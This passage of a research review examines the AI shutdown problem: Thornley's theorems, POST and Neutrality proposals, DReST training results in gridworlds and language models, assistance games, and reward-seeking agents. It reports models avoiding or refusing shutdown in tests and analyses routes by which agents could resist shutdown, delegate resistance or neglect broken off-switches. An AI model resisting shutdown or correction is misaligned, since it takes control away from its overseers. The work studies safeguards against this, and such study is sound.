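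Some language models have already avoided shutdown in tests. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply, so unclear instructions probably caused some of it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and lets the agent check that the request is genuine. Some agents refused to stop, writing that their task took priority.

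### Where completeness enters

Thornley's First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to make them press it. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent one and 90% if it tries to cause one, and that its choice affects nothing else. The theorem has six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on the menu.
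- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it will choose at the next step and evaluates its present actions accordingly.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't care about moving probability from one to the other.
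- Transitivity.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause the button to be pressed if it has the opposite preference. Interference doesn't matter to the agent in itself, so the three actions differ only in how likely they make each result, and it picks the one that makes its preferred result most likely.

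The First Theorem doesn't assume completeness, and it leaves open what an agent does if it has no preference about the button. According to the Second Theorem, this lack of preference is rare if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy Option Set Independence. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find zero to five in either a short run or a long one. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run. If the agent always prefers more facts among runs of the same length, one extra fact breaks any tie between a short run and a long one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

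The Third Theorem concerns what an agent will give up to influence the shutdown button. Suppose the fact-finder is indifferent between shutting down now and running for one more step without finding anything. If it is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first, it will sacrifice 50 facts now to stay on and find 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and an agent with no patience is of little use. Completeness matters because it leaves only three possibilities: the agent prefers to continue, prefers to stop or is indifferent. In each case, a patient agent will sacrifice facts to influence the button. The theorem doesn't cover a fourth possibility, a preferential gap.

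One could instead drop the third condition of the First Theorem by training the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that this is reliable. An agent can block shutdown with misleading arguments, decoy buttons or the help of other agents, and training may teach it to avoid only the methods it has encountered. Even a general aversion to interfering might not stop an agent that has enough to gain.

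### What a shutdown request changes

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but may drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running might still shut down when asked.

First, an urgent request to shut down should make the agent think it more likely that continuing will end badly, and it may then prefer to shut down. Second, a request changes which courses of action the agent is comparing. An agent that respects human wishes may not care whether it interferes with a button nobody has mentioned, but may care a great deal about defying an explicit request. If so, it violates the theorem's third condition.

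The first reason doesn't contradict the theorem. If a request makes the agent expect disaster from continuing, the agent prefers what happens when the button is pressed, and the theorem implies that it will try to get the button pressed. Thorstad's point is therefore about how often agents will want to stay on, not what they will do if they want to.

Both reasons also depend on what the agent values. An agent that cares only about making paperclips learns from a request to shut down that people object to what it is doing, but this isn't evidence that continuing will produce fewer paperclips. Thorstad accepts that such an agent could resist, but replies that one would have to argue that agents will care this little about what people want. It is difficult to make an agent do everything we want, but that doesn't show that it would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

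Thorstad mainly targets the use of the theorem as evidence that AI threatens human existence, and the objection is fair against that use. It is a weaker objection to looking for a safeguard, because people will also want to turn off agents that are merely defrauding someone or wasting money, and because a safeguard is most valuable when the agent has failed to learn the concern for human wishes that Thorstad relies on.

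### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes such a safeguard. A trajectory is the complete course of an agent's actions and their results up to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories and none between trajectories of different lengths. The fact-finder would prefer a short run with five facts to a short run with four, but wouldn't rank either against any long run.

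These gaps are wider than the graduate's, because a $4,000 raise would make her prefer law, whereas no number of extra facts would make a POST agent prefer a long run to a short one. If the agent can also compare every pair of trajectories of the same length, its preferences have the structure that Petersen's limit on trammelling requires.

On Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. This raises the worry that a POST agent would resist shutdown at random. Thornley replies that real agents choose between lotteries, not trajectories. Allowing shutdown might mean a 99% chance of stopping after one step and a 1% chance of stopping after two, while resisting reverses those probabilities. Thornley calls these *same-length lotteries* because the same lengths are possible under both, however different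 their probabilities.

A competent agent should always give every length a nonzero probability, whichever option it considers. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no later evidence could raise that probability, and the agent would accept a bet that would ruin it if that length occurred. But this makes the agent's behavior depend on the difference between zero and almost zero. If resisting shutdown were certain to change the length, a POST agent would choose at random whether to resist. If each length had at least a one-in-a-billion chance whether or not the agent resisted, Thornley's argument implies that it would never give up anything it values to resist.

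The next step extends POST to lotteries. Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries, or POSL, allows preferences only between lotteries with the same possible lengths. Thornley derives it from POST and three further conditions:

- Negative Dominance: as in Lederman's puzzle, a preference between lotteries requires one between their possible outcomes.
- Acyclicity: the agent's preferences never form a cycle.
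- Non-Arbitrariness: if the agent ranks any two lotteries whose possible lengths overlap only partly, it must also rank the clearest candidates for a preference. Roughly, it must prefer F to G whenever F is likely enough to give a better trajectory and never gives a worse one.

Negative Dominance covers lotteries with no run length in common, while the other two conditions, Non-Arbitrariness and Acyclicity, cover lotteries whose lengths partly overlap. Suppose one lottery gives $3 in a short run for certain, and another gives a two-thirds chance of $2 in a short run and a one-third chance of $5 in a long run. The first is better two-thirds of the time and never worse, since the agent can't compare runs of different lengths. If the agent ranks any partly overlapping pair, then under Non-Arbitrariness it must prefer the first lottery. Thornley constructs a chain of six such preferences that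 ends with the lottery it started from. Acyclicity rules that out, so the agent can't rank any partly overlapping pair.

Negative Dominance is controversial, since Lederman's Mira violates it for understandable reasons. Non-Arbitrariness is also doubtful, since an agent might rank a few partly overlapping lotteries without following a general rule about being better in most states. But the argument about shutdown doesn't depend on Non-Arbitrariness or Acyclicity, because it compares only what a lottery yields at one length with what it yields at another, and these have no length in common. Designers could also train for POSL directly.

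### Declining a profitable trade

*Neutrality* is the condition that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths. More precisely, let X and Y be same-length lotteries. If the agent finds X at least as good as Y given each possible length, and better given at least one, it reliably chooses X.

Suppose an agent can let events take their course or pay to make an early shutdown less likely:

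| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't pay | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Pay | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score pays, because paying gives it 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5 and declining gives it 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6. A neutral agent declines, because paying lowers its score by 1 whether shutdown comes early (3 instead of 4) or late (8 instead of 9). The only advantage of paying is a better chance of a late shutdown, and the neutral agent doesn't prefer late shutdowns to early ones.

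This looks like a well-known fallacy. James Joyce imagines a shady character who asks for $10 to protect your car. You would rather not have paid whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley replies that the only reason you should pay is that you prefer an intact windscreen and $10 less to a smashed windscreen. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a late shutdown with a score of 8 over an early one with a score of 4.

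### Whether POST agents must be neutral

The reply removes one reason to pay, but lacking a preference doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to decline. Suppose two utility functions represent the agent's preferences. The first uses the scores as they stand, and the second adds 10 to every early shutdown. The two functions give opposite rankings of every early outcome in the table against every late one, so the agent has the gaps that POST requires. Paying scores higher than not paying under the first function (6.5 to 6) but lower under the second (9.5 to 12), so maximality and E-admissibility both permit the agent to pay. Stochastic dominance doesn't forbid it either, because neither option is at least as likely as the other to yield a result at least as good as X for every possible outcome X.

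Thornley's derivation therefore needs a further condition, called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS). Suppose X gives lotteries X₁, …, Xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and Y gives lotteries Y₁, …, Yₙ with probabilities q₁, …, qₙ, all strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the agent has no preference between any two of the Xᵢ. Under ILPACS, the agent must prefer X to Y if it finds each Xᵢ at least as good as Yᵢ and prefers at least one Xᵢ to the corresponding Yᵢ.

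POSL and ILPACS together imply Neutrality. Let X₁ be what X yields given the shortest length, X₂ what it yields given the next shortest, and so on. By POSL, the agent has no preference between any two of these. If Y is no better than X at any length and worse at one, then by ILPACS the agent must prefer X, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

Thornley defends ILPACS with the example of an ice cream shop that spins a wheel to decide which flavour you get. If you have no preference between the flavours, you would refuse to pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. It would be especially strange to pay on Tuesdays if you let the wheel decide on Mondays, when you can choose a flavour for free.

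The example is convincing for ice cream but less so for the graduate. Suppose she faces an even chance of law or poetry and can pay a dollar to make it 60–40 in favour of poetry. Under the function that assigns 10 to law and 50 to poetry, paying raises her expected utility from 30 to 33.99. Under the function that assigns only 2 to poetry, paying lowers it. She can reasonably regard both paying and not paying as permissible, but ILPACS forbids paying. ILPACS is therefore at least as debatable a requirement of rationality as completeness.

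A designer only needs agents to be able to learn not to give something up to influence which option they get when they prefer neither, even if rationality doesn't require this. Thornley argues that ordinary training will teach it. If a coffee-fetching agent chooses at random between two identical cups, its user presumably doesn't care which cup it brings, and won't want it to bribe the barista to favour one. But the argument carries over poorly to shutdown times, because users often care how long an agent keeps working. Training on ordinary tasks could then reward the agent for giving something up to stay on. The early evidence is mixed. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), training with DReST, a reward function that gives less reward for repeating a trajectory length, roughly halved the probability that two language models would give something up to influence shutdown.

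### Neutrality+ and its price

Neutrality often doesn't determine which option an agent chooses. Suppose an agent manages a bank account for a user who will probably shut the agent down after two steps but might do so after one. The agent can earn $1 at the first step and nothing at the second, or it can invest, earning nothing at the first step and $3 at the second. Investing is worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late, so neutrality favours neither option, though an agent that never invested would be of little use.

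Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up the utilities that a lottery has at each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. If X and Y have the same finite set of possible lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ),

where uᵢ is the utility function for trajectories of length i. In the example, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

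The derivation uses neutrality and four further assumptions:

- The agent's preferences among lotteries of any single length satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, so each length has its own utility function.
- The Ramsey Yardstick puts these functions on a common scale. A gain at one length equals a gain at another if the agent is indifferent between an even chance of getting the first and an even chance of getting the second.
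- Transitivity.
- Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, which here has a narrower meaning than in the First Theorem. If X and Y give every length the same probability, the agent is indifferent between them exactly when it is indifferent between mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportions.

In the bank account example, the proof connects investing to taking the dollar through two lotteries, each with an even chance of either length. The first yields 0 at the short length and 2.5 at the long one. Investing yields 0 and 3, so by neutrality the agent prefers it to the first lottery. The second yields 1.2 and 1.3, which moves 1.2 units from the long length to the short one. By the yardstick, the agent is indifferent between the two lotteries. Taking the dollar yields 1 at both lengths, so by neutrality the agent prefers the second lottery to it. By transitivity,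 the agent prefers investing to taking the dollar.

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ can rank any two same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths. If competent agents face only such choices, it has complete preferences over everything it can actually choose. The gaps in its preferences matter indirectly, by making it ignore the probabilities of different lengths. Arguments that agents with gaps will lose out would then have little force against it, because it would never have to choose between options with a gap between them.

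But giving up completeness in this way also means giving up independence. Thornley proves this with three lotteries, where the numbers are total scores:

| Lottery | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80% chance, score 1 | 20% chance, score 6 |
| Y | 20% chance, score 1 | 80% chance, score 5 |
| Z | never | certain, score 1 |

A neutral agent prefers X to Y because X does equally well if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets Z instead. If shutdown comes late, the average score is about 1.8 for the mixture of X and Z and about 2.8 for the mixture of Y and Z, because Y makes a high-scoring late shutdown more likely than X does. The agent therefore prefers the mixture with Y, which violates independence. Thornley acknowledges that the threat of money pumps might lead such agents to change their preferences,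 but expects the change to be difficult, have downsides and be easy for people to notice.

Ignoring probabilities also makes the agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 through legal work or $2 by stealing. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%, and an agent that isn't shut down early will earn another $100. Working has an expected value of $100 and stealing $3, but the neutral agent steals because it gets a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. This is reasonable for mistakes that people can reverse, though the theft will already have happened.

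The agent also doesn't change its plans in response to news about its own future. Designers can use the yardstick to give early shutdown less weight, so that the agent acts as if it had any probabilities they choose, but those weights are fixed in advance. Suppose the user of the bank account announces that a shutdown after one step is 99% likely. Investing is now worth only 3 cents in expectation, while taking the dollar is still worth $1, but the agent invests as before.

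### When a neutral agent still resists

Neutrality prevents resistance only under a condition Thornley calls Resisting Shutdown is Costly (ReSIC): for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that has the same possible lengths, is at least as good at each of them and is better at one. The last premise is a version of maximality under which the agent picks at random among the permitted options. Neutrality, ReSIC and this premise together imply that the agent never resists. Thornley thinks ReSIC is almost always true, because resistance takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goals.

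An agent might still resist shutdown by accident. For example, it might build a paperclip factory over the shutdown button because that happens to be the most convenient place. Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down, which seems adequate, since the agent isn't trying to block any of them.

Another exception arises when the agent treats its own survival as evidence of its power. Suppose that if it allows shutdown, it can make one paperclip in a short run or three in a long one. If it resists, it makes none in a short run, but if it survives into a long one, it will conclude that it is powerful and can make ten. Neutrality doesn't rule out resisting, because resisting is worse in a short run but better in a long one. Neutrality+ requires resisting if paperclips count equally at both lengths, since 0 + 10 is more than 1 + 3.

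Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist shutdown would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore prefer to resist as feebly as possible, which in one example lowers the chance of early shutdown only from 90% to 89.99%. This reply depends on the agent drawing exactly that inference. Thornley also expects agents to be less sure of whether people will let them continue than of their own power. Surviving without resistance would then also be good news, because it would suggest that people approve of what the agent is doing.

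A more serious problem is called managing the news. Suppose a coin toss will determine whether an agent can earn an extra $3 late in its run. If the toss goes well, there is an 80% chance that people will shut the agent down before it can collect. The agent can build a robot in advance that would cut this chance to 20% and would have no effect if the toss goes badly. The agent earns $2 if shutdown comes early, with or without the robot. But the robot raises its average earnings given a late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33, because a larger share of late shutdowns then follow a good toss. If the robot is free, a neutral agent builds it, and so arranges for something else to resist shutdown on its behalf.

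The agent wouldn't pay to resist after seeing the coin, so the problem arises only if it can bind itself beforehand. Thornley argues that binding itself will usually be expensive, and that neutral agents will choose the cheapest way to do so, which will usually be easy to notice. In the example, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ and counts each dollar equally at both lengths would pay up to about 42 cents for the robot. Whether that is reassuring depends on how cheaply agents can delegate.

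Neutrality also gives an agent no reason to keep shutdown possible. If the button breaks, repairing it uses resources and affects only when the agent is likely to stop, so a neutral agent leaves it broken. Nate Soares and colleagues, who introduced the shutdown problem in 2015, wanted agents to repair such safety measures and preserve them as the system develops, but neutrality alone doesn't lead an agent to do either.

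### Successor agents and the meaning of length

A neutral agent might create other agents to help with its work, and those agents might resist shutdown. Thornley answers that the easiest way to create a helper is to copy oneself, and a copy of a neutral agent is neutral. Building a capable helper that isn't neutral would require a training process, which would give the agent an alignment problem of its own and be easier for people to detect than copying. This answer is plausible if the agent has to make its own helpers, but less reassuring if it can hire or borrow systems that someone else has trained, because a neutral agent has no preference for helpers that allow shutdown.

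Thornley suggests defining length as the number of steps until the agent receives a specific shutdown signal, so that being disabled in other ways doesn't change the length. If being hit by a car shortened it, a neutral robot wouldn't try to avoid traffic. Suppose a robot will receive the signal at the fifth step whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of being hit and earning nothing or of crossing safely and earning 1 at each of the first four steps, for an average total of 2. If it waits one step for the road to clear, it earns 3 for certain. Both options have the same length, so the robot waits.

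The same calculation applies to a person who wants to pull the plug. If there is an even chance that someone will cut the robot's power without sending the signal, and the robot can prevent this by guarding the socket for one step, guarding is worth 3 and not guarding is worth 2, so the robot guards the socket. One could widen the definition to cover every way people might deliberately stop the agent, but the agent would then have to understand what people intend. POST was appealing partly because it avoided such concepts.

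The unit of time can also cause problems. If length is measured in actions and an agent can work faster, two plans that end at the same moment may have different lengths. The agent would then have no preference for the plan that gets more done.

### Incomplete preferences in an assistance game

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* arrives at incomplete preferences from a different starting point, the assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences but has to learn them from the human's choices. The robot can carry out a proposal, do nothing, or defer to the human, who can then approve the proposal or switch the robot off.

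Suppose the robot thinks its proposal has a 60% chance of gaining the human 10 units and a 40% chance of losing them 10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Deferring to a human who always chooses correctly is worth 6, because the human blocks the proposal if it is bad. If the human makes a mistake one time in five, deferring is worth 4, which is still better than acting. But if the robot is certain that the proposal is good, deferring to this fallible human is worth 8 and acting is worth 10, so the robot doesn't defer. The paper proves that a robot always stays under the supervision of a fully rational human, but stays under a fallible human's supervision only if it accounts for its own uncertainty about what the human wants.

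Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and requiring them to pick one, even if their preferences are incomplete. Someone like the graduate might pick different careers if asked repeatedly to choose between law and poetry. A robot that assumes complete preferences will interpret the differences as errors and conclude that her judgement is unreliable, which gives it less reason to defer to her.

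The paper's solution is to let people select more than one option. The robot then models their choices with a choice function and learns several utility functions instead of one. Two of the choice functions the paper considers correspond to maximality and E-admissibility when the options are gambles.

In the assistance game, the robot tries to accurately represent gaps in the human's preferences. POST instead puts gaps in the agent's own preferences. By design, these don't match what people want, since people usually care when an agent stops. Evidence that human preferences are incomplete therefore doesn't support POST, and the assistance game would be worth studying even if POST failed.

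For shutdown itself, the paper departs from expected utility theory in a different way. If the value of obeying a shutdown instruction is simply added to the value of the task, a valuable enough task outweighs any finite penalty for disobeying. The paper therefore makes the value of shutting down depend on what the human has said, and gives obedience lexical priority, so no gain on the task can compensate for evading an instruction. These non-Archimedean preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.

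Lexical priority addresses some problems that neutrality does not. For example, an agent that prioritises obeying future instructions has a reason to repair a broken shutdown button. But the agent must still recognise what counts as evading an instruction, which is the difficulty Thornley raised about training an aversion. The paper also acknowledges that it is hard to learn from preference data how the value of shutdown depends on the instruction.

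When outcomes are uncertain, an agent that gave absolute priority to minimising the chance of disobedience would refuse any task, however valuable, that raised this chance by one in a billion. Since almost every action changes the chance slightly, the value of a task would hardly ever affect what the agent did.

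## Training agents to lack preferences, and agents that seek reward

Ordinary training can teach an agent preferences that POST rules out. If a long run earns more reward than a short one, the agent learns to choose the long run every time. Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) avoids this by reducing the reward each time the agent repeats a run length. But an agent trained this way might have a gap in its preferences between runs of different lengths, or it might only have learned to maximize reward, and these two kinds of agent could behave differently after training.

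### How DReST works

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced DReST in gridworlds, small grids of squares where an agent moves to collect coins. In a typical gridworld, the agent shuts down after two steps, just long enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button first, it gets a third step and can reach a coin worth 4 instead.

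The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row. Each play is a "mini-episode", and the agent has no record of the lengths it chose in earlier ones. In the i-th mini-episode, a coin worth c earns a reward of

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1;
- a is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the same length;
- k is the number of lengths available;
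- m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length.

Dividing by m makes the lengths comparable, because the best short run and the best long run both earn 1 before the discount. The term (i − 1)/k is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length so far if it had divided its choices equally. The discount lowers the reward for lengths the agent has chosen more often than that and raises it for lengths chosen less often.

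Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the short run twice. In the third mini-episode, the exponent for another short run is 2 − 2/2 = 1, which multiplies the reward by 0.9. The exponent for a long run is 0 − 2/2 = −1, which multiplies the reward by about 1.11.

An agent that remembered its two short runs would now choose the long run with certainty. An agent without a memory has to use the same probabilities every time. In a series of two mini-episodes, always choosing the short run earns 1.949 in total, while tossing a fair coin each time earns 2.001 on average. An agent with a memory could earn 2.054 by switching lengths after the first mini-episode, so it would have no reason to randomise.

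Thornley and colleagues measure the results with two scores, written in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday ideas:

- NEUTRALITY is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l). With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.
- USEFULNESS is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose. It equals Σ Pr(l) × E(C | l)/max E(C | l), where C is the value of the coins collected.

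They prove that if a series has more than one mini-episode, any policy that maximises expected reward under DReST gets the highest possible score on both measures. The discount factor is always positive, so collecting more coins always increases the reward. The best run of each length earns the same reward before the discount, and repeating a length lowers the reward, so the agent maximises its expected reward by choosing every length equally often.

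### Gridworld agents

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on simple agents that store action probabilities for each situation in a table. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 mini-episodes each. The ordinary agents pressed the delay button almost every time and scored 0.20 for NEUTRALITY. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, scored 0.99, and collected the best coin for whichever length they chose. They scored slightly lower for USEFULNESS, at 0.90 compared with the ordinary agents' 0.94.

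Outside a gridworld, designers may not know m, the most an agent could achieve in a run of a given length. Thornley and colleagues therefore tried training agents without dividing by m, while making the coin for one length worth up to ten times as much as the coin for the other. NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5, so the agents chose neither length more than about 89% of the time. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough. But each of these agents was trained in only one gridworld, so the experiment couldn't test whether the behaviour carries over to new situations.

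The follow-up study, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others, whose layouts they had not seen even in rotated or mirrored form. It used two standard training algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). These were the scores on the new gridworlds:

| Algorithm | Reward | NEUTRALITY | USEFULNESS |
|---|---|---|---|
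| PPO | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

An agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score a NEUTRALITY of 0.75. The researchers had not expected DReST to improve USEFULNESS. They suggest that choosing at random keeps agents from memorising their training gridworlds. With PPO, the ordinary agents did better than the DReST agents on the gridworlds they trained on (0.95 to 0.89) and worse on new ones, which fits this explanation. But the researchers tried 48 combinations of settings for the DReST agents and only 18 for the ordinary ones, so better tuning may account for part of the difference.

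The DReST agents overtook the ordinary agents on new gridworlds within the first tenth of training, even though playing each gridworld 32 times in a row could have made their training much slower.

### Language models that can pay to stay on

The same study trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. In one prompt, the model has to write a policy memo. By default it runs for 40,000 steps and can produce a memo that scores 7 or 6. It can also request 60,000 steps and produce a memo that scores 10 or 8. DReST rewards an even split between the best short option and the best long one.

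On new kinds of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing a longer run fell from 99.5% before training to 48.7% afterwards, and Llama's fell from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both trained models also almost never chose the worse option of either length, so their choices fit the pattern POST requires.

These prompts state exactly how long each run will last. To test for Neutrality, the researchers wrote 500 prompts with uncertain shutdown times, like the 60/40 example. In these prompts, paying to delay shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score at each possible run length. The models had not trained on any prompts like these.

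| Model | Mean probability of paying, before | After | Prompts where paying was the likeliest answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 | 0.30 | 59% | 1% |
| Llama | 0.42 | 0.23 | 53% | 0% |

If DReST had only made the models more random, both probabilities would have moved towards 0.5. Instead, Qwen's fell below 0.5 and Llama's moved further from it. But Neutrality requires an agent never to pay. Qwen still pays about three times in ten when its answers are sampled according to its probabilities, though almost never when it always gives its most likely answer. The researchers define a preference as a reliable choice, so by their definition the trained models have no preference between paying and not paying.

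The drop may also have a simpler explanation. Training made both models request extra time less often, so they may have learned to avoid any option that prolongs a run. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports three controls that help to test this, with 200 prompts each. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when doing so improved the score for every length, was close to indifferent when it carried no penalty, and weakly opposed it when it lowered both the expected score and the scores for each length. Qwen's results are roughly what Neutrality predicts. Llama remained reluctant even when influencing shutdown carried no penalty or improved every score, so part of its drop probably comes from avoiding such options in general.

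In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, DReST cut the rate at which the model influenced a human overseer from 91% to 47%. The controls matter because a model answering at random would influence the overseer about half the time.

In all these prompts, the models choose from a lettered list with the scores written out, and nothing actually shuts them down. The researchers plan to test agents that carry out tasks on a computer. They acknowledge that training POST robustly may be as hard as training good values, in which case POST would be a poor safeguard against bad ones. They expect POST to be easier to train, because it is a simple condition and trainers can easily observe how long a run lasted.

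### What neutral agents give up

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents perform much worse, because a neutral agent ignores that pressing the delay button would give it time to collect more coins.

The USEFULNESS score doesn't reflect this loss. An agent that always collects the coin worth 4 and an agent that picks between the coins worth 2 and 4 with equal probability both score 1, although the second collects only 3 on average. If the coin in the long run were worth 100 instead of 4, the second agent would average 51 and still score 1. Thorstad points out that adding coins that only a long run can reach can make the loss arbitrarily large. As a proportion of what the agent could have collected, the loss is at most half if it divides its choices equally between two lengths, but can be up to 90% with ten.

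The researchers had already conceded that the number of coins collected is closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They reject it as a target because an agent that maximised it would prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown. In the first version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, which appeared before Thorstad's paper, they also argued that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, because such an agent chooses at random between lengths only when it knows exactly how long each option will last. Otherwise, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ still invests in long projects, much as people would still save for old age if they couldn't affect how long they lived.

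This answers the objection about tossing coins, but not the objection about buying time. Suppose an agent could finish a job worth $1,000 by spending $1 to renew the lease on its server. Its user would want it to spend the dollar. A neutral agent won't spend it if the dollar buys only a better chance of running longer. The user can renew the lease instead, so the loss is greatest when nobody is supervising the agent. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because the safeguard is the agent's unwillingness to pay for more time. The researchers have not yet measured the loss in realistic work.

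### Agents that care about reward itself

Thornley's proposal assumes that training gives an agent preferences about what happens during a run, such as how many coins it collects. An agent might instead come to care about the reward. Such an agent can compare any two trajectories by their expected rewards, so its preferences are complete. Thornley's shutdown theorems then apply to it if it meets their other conditions. It will try to prevent or cause shutdown, depending on which it expects to bring more reward. It may leave the shutdown button alone if it expects a penalty for interfering, but only when it thinks that whatever assigns the reward would notice.

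During DReST training, such an agent would also choose lengths at random, because that earns the most reward. Similarly, a footballer who sends half of all penalties to the left and half to the right does so because it is the best way to score against a goalkeeper who would exploit a pattern, not because the footballer is torn between the two sides.

Thornley and colleagues argue that DReST agents have gaps because their choices are insensitive to small improvements. In long runs, the agents reliably collect a coin worth 2 instead of one worth 1. But they choose at random between a short run with a coin worth 1 and a long run with either coin.

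This test doesn't distinguish a preferential gap from reward-seeking, because DReST divides each coin's value by the maximum available for that run length. In a long run, the coin worth 1 earns a reward of 1 when it is the only coin, and the coin worth 2 earns the same reward when it is the best coin. Improving the best long run therefore leaves its reward unchanged, so an agent with a complete ranking of rewards would make exactly the choices that Thornley and colleagues describe. This follows from the DReST formula, although neither study discusses it.

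Thornley and colleagues could answer that these agents lack a preference on their behavioural definition, which they use because behaviour is what matters for shutdown. They could instead define lacking a preference as sticking with the status quo, but some choices have no status quo. Their definition is reasonable, but we can't use it to predict what the agent will do outside training, where a lack of preference and a desire for reward can lead to different behaviour.

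In the 60/40 example, suppose a reward-seeking agent believes that DReST will determine its reward. Before the discount, its expected reward is 0.6 × 4/4 + 0.4 × 9/9 = 1 if it doesn't pay and 0.3 × 3/4 + 0.7 × 8/9, or about 0.85, if it does. The discount also favours not paying, because 60/40 is a more even split than 30/70. The agent therefore declines to pay, as a neutral agent would. But if it comes to believe that its reward is its total score, it will pay, because paying raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5.

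A reward-seeking agent can violate Neutrality even if it knows that DReST still applies. After two short runs, a long run earns 1.11 times the usual reward and another short run earns 0.9 times, so an agent that found out about its earlier runs would give up to 19% of its score to get a long one. Even without memory of those runs, the agent would sacrifice some of its score to balance the lengths more evenly. Suppose shutdown comes early 90% of the time, and the agent can reduce this to 50% by giving up some of its score. In a series of 32 mini-episodes with λ at 0.9, as in the neural-network gridworld experiments, it would give up about 30%, while a neutral agent would give up nothing.

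Reward-seeking also undermines the ice cream shop argument that an agent which leaves its free choices to chance should not give anything up to change the odds. Suppose an agent can choose the length of its run on half of its tasks, and chooses long and short runs equally often. On the other half it has only a 10% chance of a long run, and it gives something up to raise this to 50%. It could have had just as many long runs overall without this sacrifice by choosing the long run 90% of the time when it had the choice. The agent's policy is therefore wasteful, and training should discourage it. But if the agent wants DReST reward, it has a reason not to choose the long run 90% of the time, because repeating a length lowers the reward.

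### Whether trained models seek reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides the best evidence on whether real models have this motive. The study defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Reward-seeking is hard to observe in ordinary use because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that wants to please the grader behaves the same as one that wants to do what its developers intend.

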